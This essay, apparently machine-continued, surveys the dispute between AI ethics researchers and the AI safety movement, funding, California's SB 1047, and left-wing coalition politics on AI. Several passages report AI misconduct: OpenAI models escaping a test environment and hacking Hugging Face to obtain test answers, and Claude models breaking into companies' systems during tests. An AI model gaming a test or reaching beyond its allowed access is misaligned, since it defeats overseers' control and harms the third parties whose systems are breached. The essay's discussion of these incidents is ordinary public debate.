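The suspicion about regulation looks stronger. Altman urged Congress to regulate AI, but he also lobbied in the European Union and briefly threatened to leave if its rules became too onerous. In November 2023 he said that current models did not need heavy regulation and that the next couple of generations probably would not either.

The AI ethics researcher Inioluwa Deborah Raji suggested that if technology giants have to be the villain somehow, they would rather the harm be "abstract and long-term". On this view, companies need not invent the fear of extinction, only find it more comfortable than questions about a product that is hurting someone today. Lovely found this far more plausible than the idea that companies want people to think their products might kill everyone, and Altman's preference for regulating future models supports him.

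The science fiction writer and technology critic Cory Doctorow has a related worry. According to Solove's discussion of his 2026 book, *Cory Doctorow’s The Reverse Centaur’s Guide to Life After AI* (2026), talk of AI as an uncontrollable monster hides the people who make and deploy it. This is a fair criticism of some extinction talk, but it applies less to Lovely, who, in arguing for "AI reform," blames the companies for both present harms and possible catastrophes.

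By 2026, some of the AI industry's investors were openly opposing the fear of extinction. Marc Andreessen's firm a16z had published his essay comparing that fear to the myth of Prometheus and to *Frankenstein*. McKenzie, who discloses that a16z produces his podcast, notes that the firm and OpenAI cofounder Greg Brockman are major funders of Leading the Future, a political fund. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, reports that industry insiders were promoting the claim that AI safety is a "psyop", perhaps one run for the big technology companies. A critic who dismisses the fear as industry propaganda may therefore now be repeating a claim that part of the industry wants people to believe.

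### Who has the money?

Raji told Lovely that much of the animosity between the camps exists because "one side has just way more money and power than the other side". By one estimate, AI safety start-ups and nonprofits received $144 million in 2022, four times as much as in 2020. Lovely found no equivalent figure for AI ethics. AI companies had far more money than either camp. OpenSecrets, which tracks political spending, reported about $94 million of AI lobbying in the United States in the first three months of 2023. At that rate, a year of lobbying would have cost more than twice what the safety groups received in 2022.

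More recent descriptions of the funding are vague. Johnston, who defends people who warn about AI, agrees that many well-funded groups are trying to publicise the danger. McKenzie guesses that the world should spend tens or hundreds of billions of dollars on the problem, and that this is 1,000 to 10,000 times what it spends now.

Safety advocates also had access to powerful people long before they had public support. Altman credited Eliezer Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind get early money from the investor Peter Thiel and with playing a critical role in the decision to start OpenAI. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million for safety work two years before the company set up its for-profit arm. From an ethics researcher's point of view, safety advocates had helped build the industry they were warning about.

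Ethics researchers inside the companies had a harder time. Timnit Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team until the company forced her out in late 2020, after a dispute over a draft paper. Nearly 2,700 Google employees signed a letter supporting her, but Geoffrey Hinton, then also at Google, did not. After Hinton left in 2023 to speak freely about extinction, CNN asked him why he had not supported a fellow whistleblower. He said her concerns were "rather different" from his and not "as existentially serious".

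Hinton had been asked about Gebru, a colleague who lost her job in a dispute over criticism of AI. Few people would disagree with him if he only meant that extinction would be worse than a biased model, but a company that can get rid of one critic can also get rid of someone who warns about losing control of AI. Gebru later called for stronger whistleblower protection, which GovAI also recommends. Google did not show much interest in extinction either. DeepMind's ethics board, whose members included a leading existential risk researcher, met only once, in 2015.

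Faine Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, makes the complaint about money through satire. She imagines a country that ignores its aviation experts and pays new graduates and eccentric bloggers to study whether superintelligent dogs will grow thumbs and fly drones into people. She implies that the money would otherwise have gone to the experts. Some of it might have, but much of the early funding for AI safety came from effective altruists, who would probably have spent it on malaria or factory farming instead. Raji's claim about influence is easier to support, because a group with more money can hire more staff to talk to politicians, whether or not it took that money from anyone else.

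### Stochastic parrots

The draft paper that Google objected to became one of the most famous in machine learning. In it, Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and others argued that large language models damage the environment, amplify social biases and stitch words together "without any reference to meaning". They called such a model a "stochastic parrot" because it picks words by probability and, like a parrot, does not know what they refer to.

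Bender distinguishes the form of language, the words themselves, from meaning, which connects words to things outside the text. A language model learns by predicting the next word in a huge amount of text, so its training data contains only form. She argues that training on form alone therefore "cannot in principle" teach a model meaning, and that when its answers seem thoughtful, the reader is supplying the thought. If she is right, companies are selling something that does not exist, and the danger comes from people who trust it. In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna call artificial intelligence "a bill of goods" and write that it will not replace your job but will make it "a lot shittier".

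Doctorow takes a similar view and calls AI a "spicy autocomplete machine". He thinks bosses are firing productive workers and replacing them with software that cannot do the work. *Cory Doctorow Is Making Peace with AI* (Jain, 2026) describes him as alert to the circular financing behind the AI boom but not alarmed about an existential threat.

Dan Kagan-Kans argues in Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* that this view has become the standard one among left-wing intellectuals. He finds versions of the claim that a chatbot only rearranges or predicts text in The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and n+1. He says these writers mistake a description of how the technology works for proof that it does not matter. To predict text well across millions of cases, a model may have to build some representation of the world the text describes. Developers also no longer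 train models only to predict text; they reward answers that people prefer and train models to work through problems step by step.

Kagan-Kans compares these writers to conservatives who said that carbon dioxide makes up too little of the atmosphere to warm the planet. He also points out that no evidence about what models can do could refute Bender's claim, because it includes the phrase "in principle". The claim is therefore about the definition of understanding, although many people who repeat it think they are talking about abilities.

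Lovely concedes that the sceptics had reasons. The technology industry spent years promoting cryptocurrencies, and its leaders are building AI while saying it might destroy the world. His evidence about the left is four quotations and some social media posts, which cannot show what most of it believes, and he mentions Bernie Sanders as an exception. Not all the magazines treated AI as unimportant. n+1's *Large Language Muddle* (2025) called it an "upheaval" and raised concerns about universities and the energy that data centres use. But it also predicted that progress would stall, weeks before three companies released much better models. The Nation has since published *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026), in which Futrelle tells readers to be afraid and calls for aggressive regulation.

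By late 2026, it was no longer reasonable to say that AI was too weak to matter. AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, and a computer checked every step, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into real companies' systems during tests, after a mistake left the models connected to the internet. Bender could still be right that Claude understands nothing in her sense, but a program can break into a computer network without that kind of understanding.

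None of this shows that AI will escape human control or kill anyone, so a sceptic can still doubt both. Cooper (2026) expresses this kind of doubt in *AI Safety Needs More Evidence and Less Fruitcake Speculation*, published in the left-wing American Prospect. Much of Doctorow's argument about work also still holds, since a boss can use a very capable system to make someone's job miserable.

Lovely told McKenzie that AI models' abilities are so uneven that he sympathises with people who think the models' fluency is fooling us. But he thinks many of these people dislike Altman and Elon Musk and let this affect their judgement of the technology. He quotes Kristian Lum, one of the ethics researchers who saw the problem early. She wrote in May 2023 that language models posed one certain existential risk, which was to the credibility of her own field if it kept calling them snake oil.

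### The comparison with climate change

Safety advocates often answer the distraction objection by asking whether concern about long-term warming distracts from air pollution and oil spills. The comparison works well when the two harms have the same source. Burning less coal, for example, reduces both soot and carbon dioxide. Lovely argues for AI reform in the same way. He thinks the competition that led companies to release chatbots that encouraged teenagers to kill themselves could also lead them to release a system nobody can control. If so, slowing the companies down would reduce both dangers.

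But many policies deal with only one of the two. A filter on a chimney can remove soot but leave the carbon dioxide. European governments encouraged diesel cars partly because the cars emit less carbon dioxide, but their exhaust made city air worse. In AI, an audit for racial bias in lending would do little to stop a system from escaping control, and a rule that covers only future models does nothing for someone whose loan application a current model has rejected.

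The evidence for climate change is also very different. Scientists can measure warming, and they still took nearly a century to agree on its cause. Lovely admits that the idea of permanently losing control to machines is "far from a scientific consensus", but argues that AI may not leave us decades to reach one. That is a good reason to act before the evidence is complete, but a government would still have to decide how much to spend on preventing extinction when it could spend the same money on harms it can already measure.

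## Can the left and the AI safety movement work together?

In 2024, parts of the left and the AI safety movement worked together on a California bill called SB 1047. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and would have required their developers to run safety tests, as Brice (2024) reported in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*. According to Lovely's Jacobin article *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024), a developer could have owed damages and further penalties if its model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage and its safeguards had fallen short of industry best practice or government standards. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers. No American law had yet required AI companies to guard against catastrophes, because lawmakers in Washington preferred voluntary promises.

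The sponsors of SB 1047 were already a mixed group. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 extinction statement, joined with the youth group Encode Justice and with Economic Security California Action, a progressive group that campaigns on inequality. The service workers' union SEIU and Elon Musk both supported the bill. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it, and dozens of AI workers signed a letter in its favour. Anthropic called it good on balance after lawmakers accepted some of the changes it wanted. Few members of the public took part, though. *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts a little over 4,000 calls to the governor and 7,000 signatures on a petition, in a state of 39 million people.

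OpenAI, Meta and the former House speaker Nancy Pelosi opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, according to Friedland (2024) in *Governor Newsom Vetoes Sweeping AI Regulation, SB 1047*. So did Marc Andreessen's firm, a16z. Lovely covered the fight full-time for nearly three months. His stories, listed in *All My Coverage of California AI Safety Bill SB 1047*, include one about a push poll, a survey worded to turn people against something. In another, he and Shakeel Hashim called a16z's campaign "as misleading as it gets". Lovely thought the companies mainly wanted to avoid liability but could not say so, so they attacked versions of the bill that did not exist. He also wrote opinion pieces supporting the bill, so he took part in the fight as well as reporting on it.

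Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his letter, quoted in GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s AI safety bill*, he warned that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored where companies used their models and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions", as the forum discussion *Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047* points out. Ethics researchers often make a similar argument to his second one, that the danger of a system depends on who uses it and for what. Lovely blamed the lobbying for the veto, but it is hard to tell from outside how much it mattered.

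That same month, Newsom signed bills that protect performers from deepfakes and make developers disclose their training data. A governor can satisfy some members of a coalition this way without giving the others anything. SAG-AFTRA had supported SB 1047 even though it did little for actors, but other allies might settle for a bill that addresses only their own concerns.

The safety movement later recovered part of what it had lost. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December. Neither law includes SB 1047's provision making companies liable for disasters, which the industry disliked most.

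### Do allies have to believe each other?

Lovely wants an alliance like this on a much larger scale. Vox headlined its September 2026 interview with him "The people who fear AI are wasting time fighting each other", and the interviewer, Marina Bolotnikova, praised him for rising above "warring tribes". He had already written in *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, that the camps' quarrel "hides the more meaningful divide" between both of them and the industry.

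Lovely's August 2026 essay for Time, *OpenAI's Warning Shot Taught Us Something We Should Already Know*, shows how he hopes to bring the left and the AI safety movement together. It describes how two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to get the answers to their test. The attack took more than 17,000 actions. Safety advocates saw it as a warning of worse to come. Lovely agrees but says that nobody should have needed the warning, because a machine that replaces all labour would be democratically illegitimate even if it were safe. He writes that companies should not pursue such a machine without "strong public buy-in and a scientific consensus on safety". Socialists and safety researchers can both support that demand, since it covers democratic consent as well as safety.

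Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September tested whether people on the left would accept such an offer. Coxon had said that almost everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic believed there was a decent chance that their systems could "kill us all" by the end of the decade. Several colleagues still at the two companies publicly agreed, including Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Franzen (2026) notes in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that Hubinger put the chance of extinction within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Two more researchers then left their jobs, and newspapers and television channels of every political leaning covered the story.

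People who rarely talked about AI began asking Brian Merchant whether it was going to kill them, and he told them no. He wrote that AI systems have hacked companies and drawn up lists of people to kill, but that they did so because people had "programmed, calibrated, and directed them to". Insiders had warned for years that AI might kill people. Merchant suggested that the public listened this time because the companies had become far richer, their products were everywhere, and people had seen how the executives behaved and what data centres did to their towns. Though he disagreed with the warnings, he hoped the fear would help the movement against big technology companies.

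Merchant's claim that people directed the systems fits the kill lists better than the Hugging Face attack, since OpenAI does not seem to have asked its models to break into another company. But he could reply that OpenAI is still responsible because it built the models and ran the test. A court could hold the company liable without deciding whether Merchant or Coxon is right about extinction. Their disagreement matters more for proposals to halt the technology altogether, because the case for a halt depends much more on how bad things could get.

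Others on the left did not want the help. Eight days after Coxon resigned, Richard Seymour called extinction by AI a fantasy in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) and repeated the objections that talk of it is marketing and a distraction. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* is closer to Lovely's position. It leaves open whether AI will cause extinction and asks why anyone would give ruthless private companies so much power over the future.

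Some effective altruists have the opposite problem to Merchant's, because they share the fear of extinction but reject many of the left's other complaints about AI. In *Conflicted on AI Politics*, a programmer on the Effective Altruism Forum says that technological progress has given the world more artists than ever, and that automating a task is usually good because it frees people for other work. The writer imagines a big lever marked "AI: faster or slower" and notes that people who make the left's complaints want to push it the same way. Political movements generally need members with very different values, but the writer is uneasy about joining in when allies reflexively emphasise the bad side of every change.

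An alliance can survive this sort of disagreement as long as its members want the same policies, but a compromise would cause trouble. If the industry offered to stop the most dangerous research in exchange for being allowed to keep automating offices, the programmer might accept, but Lovely would refuse because he thinks the automation is itself a disaster.

### Would a popular movement forget about extinction?

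Much of the safety movement used to deliberately avoid the public. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes how the movement's members worked through long blog posts and closed meetings with officials, partly because they feared that publicity would start a race to build superintelligence. A protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026 drew a couple of hundred people at most, nearly all white and mostly men. Yet many Americans dislike AI. In an NBC News poll, voters' net opinion of AI was lower than that of ICE, the deportation agency.

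People mostly dislike AI for reasons other than the risk of extinction. A 2025 poll by the research group Seismic found that extinction came last among people's worries about AI in every demographic group. Alex McCoy, who works on building a left coalition at the advocacy group Humans First, therefore thinks campaigners should start with jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. He calls these the "symptoms" and says the disease is a small group of billionaires with no one to restrain them. His view is close to Lovely's argument for AI reform. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that warns the public about extinction, calls issues like jobs and surveillance "side roads" to the same destination.

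The policy commentator Anton Leicht fears that a movement trying to please everyone would drop the risk of extinction, the one concern that the safety movement exists to address. He also thinks that the safety movement could lose its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation if it ran a campaign badly. McCoy replies that Congress will pass laws about AI anyway, and that whoever has organised voters will shape those laws.

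SB 1047 is some evidence against Leicht's view. Actors, feminists and a service workers' union supported a bill about catastrophes, and nobody had to add provisions on deepfakes or working hours to win them over. The weaker version that later became law dropped the liability rule but still dealt with catastrophic risk. However, safety groups had helped to write SB 1047 and asked the others to join. They would have much less control over a movement that began with neighbours opposing a data centre.

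Frightening people could also lead some of them to violence. In April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written about existential risk and posted in an online forum run by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer argues that organised politics gives angry people an alternative to violence, and that decades of climate activism have led to few attacks on oil executives. But how campaigners talk still matters. The Center for AI Safety had earlier parted with Sherman, two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him saying the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the labs down. He said he regretted the language.

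Effective altruists may be the wrong people to lead a popular movement. A former Biden official told Politico that Silicon Valley considers them nearly as left-wing as Senator Elizabeth Warren, while the left in Washington thinks "EAs are the devil". Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruism has grown too close to the AI companies and too open to handing the future to machines, and that humanists should lead the movement instead. This would remove an obstacle for many on the left, but the movement would also lose some of its most experienced people and perhaps its largest donors.

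### Will AI become a partisan issue?

If safety becomes a left-wing cause, conservatives may oppose it for that reason alone. In *The Left Is Right About AI*, Day (2026), a senior editor at The American Conservative, thinks this has begun. He sees a consensus forming on the right that "AI doomerism" is foolish or worse. Day usually attacks the liberal columnist Ezra Klein, but he agrees with Klein that society depends on digital systems in which AI agents do not act reliably. He thinks this was speculation until the Hugging Face attack confirmed it. His magazine's executive director disagrees with him.

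The left may not be able to prevent this by keeping quiet. According to *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*, a summary of an interview with the journalist, Andreessen and the Trump adviser David Sacks have tied AI safety to "woke" identity politics. Few safety advocates had given them much reason to, since most spoke in terms of probability and technical research. A socialist campaign might make the label more convincing, but opponents were already using it.

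Sun also describes opposition to AI that crosses party lines. Unions worry about jobs, social conservatives about AI companions, environmentalists about data centres, and advocates of states' rights about Washington overriding local laws. The Future of Life Institute, a safety organisation, has tried to bring such people together at its Pro-Human Assembly. Bernie Sanders and the teachers' union leader Randi Weingarten took part, as did Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Our source for this is hostile: *AI and the Anti-AI Movement are Threats* (Greenfield, 2026), which treats the gathering as alarmism and stresses the institute's contacts with Chinese researchers. The institute also had Lovely on its podcast in October.

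Lovely says his book has "cross-partisan appeal". His main evidence is Gregory Conti, a Princeton political scientist and senior fellow at the conservative Manhattan Institute, who recommended the book to sceptics and adopted Lovely's phrase "obsoleting project". Conti's own essays that July, in Compact and The Free Press, were titled "Big Tech's War on Human Achievement" and "The End of Vocation". One professor's support doesn't establish a trend, but it suggests that conservatives might accept Lovely's opposition to machines that replace everyone, since someone who thinks work gives life meaning can share it without blaming capitalism.

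Other conservatives remain unconvinced. An essay from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, calls Lovely a "prophet" on one side of a misleading choice between machines and humans. It argues that people will still decide what AI is for.

### Sanders, Casar and Bores

Sanders's interest in superintelligence grew out of his concern about jobs. In October 2025 his Senate staff warned in a report that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years, and in December he called for a moratorium on new data centres. In February 2026 he met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares at their institute in Berkeley. They had just written a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. He later held an event on AI safety at the Capitol with Chinese researchers.

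In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and set up a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, objected that the bill would cover systems people already use. By November, Casar was prioritizing a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Congress has not passed either ban.

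Lovely had been urging socialists to take up AI safety since 2024, but Yudkowsky and Soares seem more likely to have influenced Sanders, who met them seven months before Lovely's book came out. Sanders had also spent decades attacking the power of billionaires, so he needed little persuading to distrust those behind AI.

The same caution applies to Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member who wrote the RAISE Act. Bores calls *Obsolete* "a masterpiece", but his bill became law nine months before the book appeared. When he ran for Congress, he became the first target of Leading the Future, a political fund backed by AI investors and executives. By spring 2026, the fund had reported raising more than $75 million and claimed to have raised $140 million. Its decision to target Bores first suggests that at least some people in the industry saw even a modest state law as a threat.

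### Which policies could they share?

The left and the AI safety movement both want whistleblower protection, and they can support it without agreeing on whether AI could cause human extinction. It helps an employee who finds a discriminatory model as much as one who finds a dangerous model. Lovely argued for a new whistleblower law in the New York Times on the day Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's AI safety bill.

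Liability is nearly as easy to agree on, but it addresses less of what safety advocates worry about. The threat of a lawsuit gives a company a reason to fix a faulty lending model, but it deters too little when a model might cause a trillion dollars of damage, because the company could not pay that much. After an extinction, no one could sue at all. Safety advocates therefore also want outside experts to test models before release. Ethics researchers want outside testing too, though they would look for bias while safety researchers would look for the ability to hack or escape control. A law that gave inspectors enough access could allow both kinds of test.

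The left and the AI safety movement disagree about whether to halt AI development, and so do people within the safety movement. Lovely and Yudkowsky want a halt. Days after Coxon's resignation, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, instead called for companies and countries to cooperate to "pace" development and let in more outside observers. Merchant wants to stop the "predatory, profiteering, and extractive form of AI", a demand that concerns who controls the technology more than how capable it becomes.

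Data-centre bans are popular with the left because local people can win them. Residents can see the building and complain about its noise and electricity use, and a town council can refuse permission. Many safety advocates doubt that the bans help. Rogé Karma titled an August 2026 essay in The Atlantic "Data Centers Are a Distraction", and Leicht cites moratoriums as an example of something that rallies a crowd without being good policy. A company that one town turns away can build in another, or in a country with weaker rules. Enough refusals could still slow the industry by making computing power scarcer and more expensive, but a national limit on the largest training runs would address the danger more directly.

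Export controls on advanced chips are probably the hardest issue to agree on. Amodei and many other safety advocates support them because they might keep China behind and give American companies room to be careful. Lovely thinks fear of foreign rivals drives the race, and a government trying to hold China back may find it harder to persuade China to stop alongside it. Sanders's event with Chinese scientists was an attempt at cooperation, and Greenfield cited it as a reason to distrust the whole movement.
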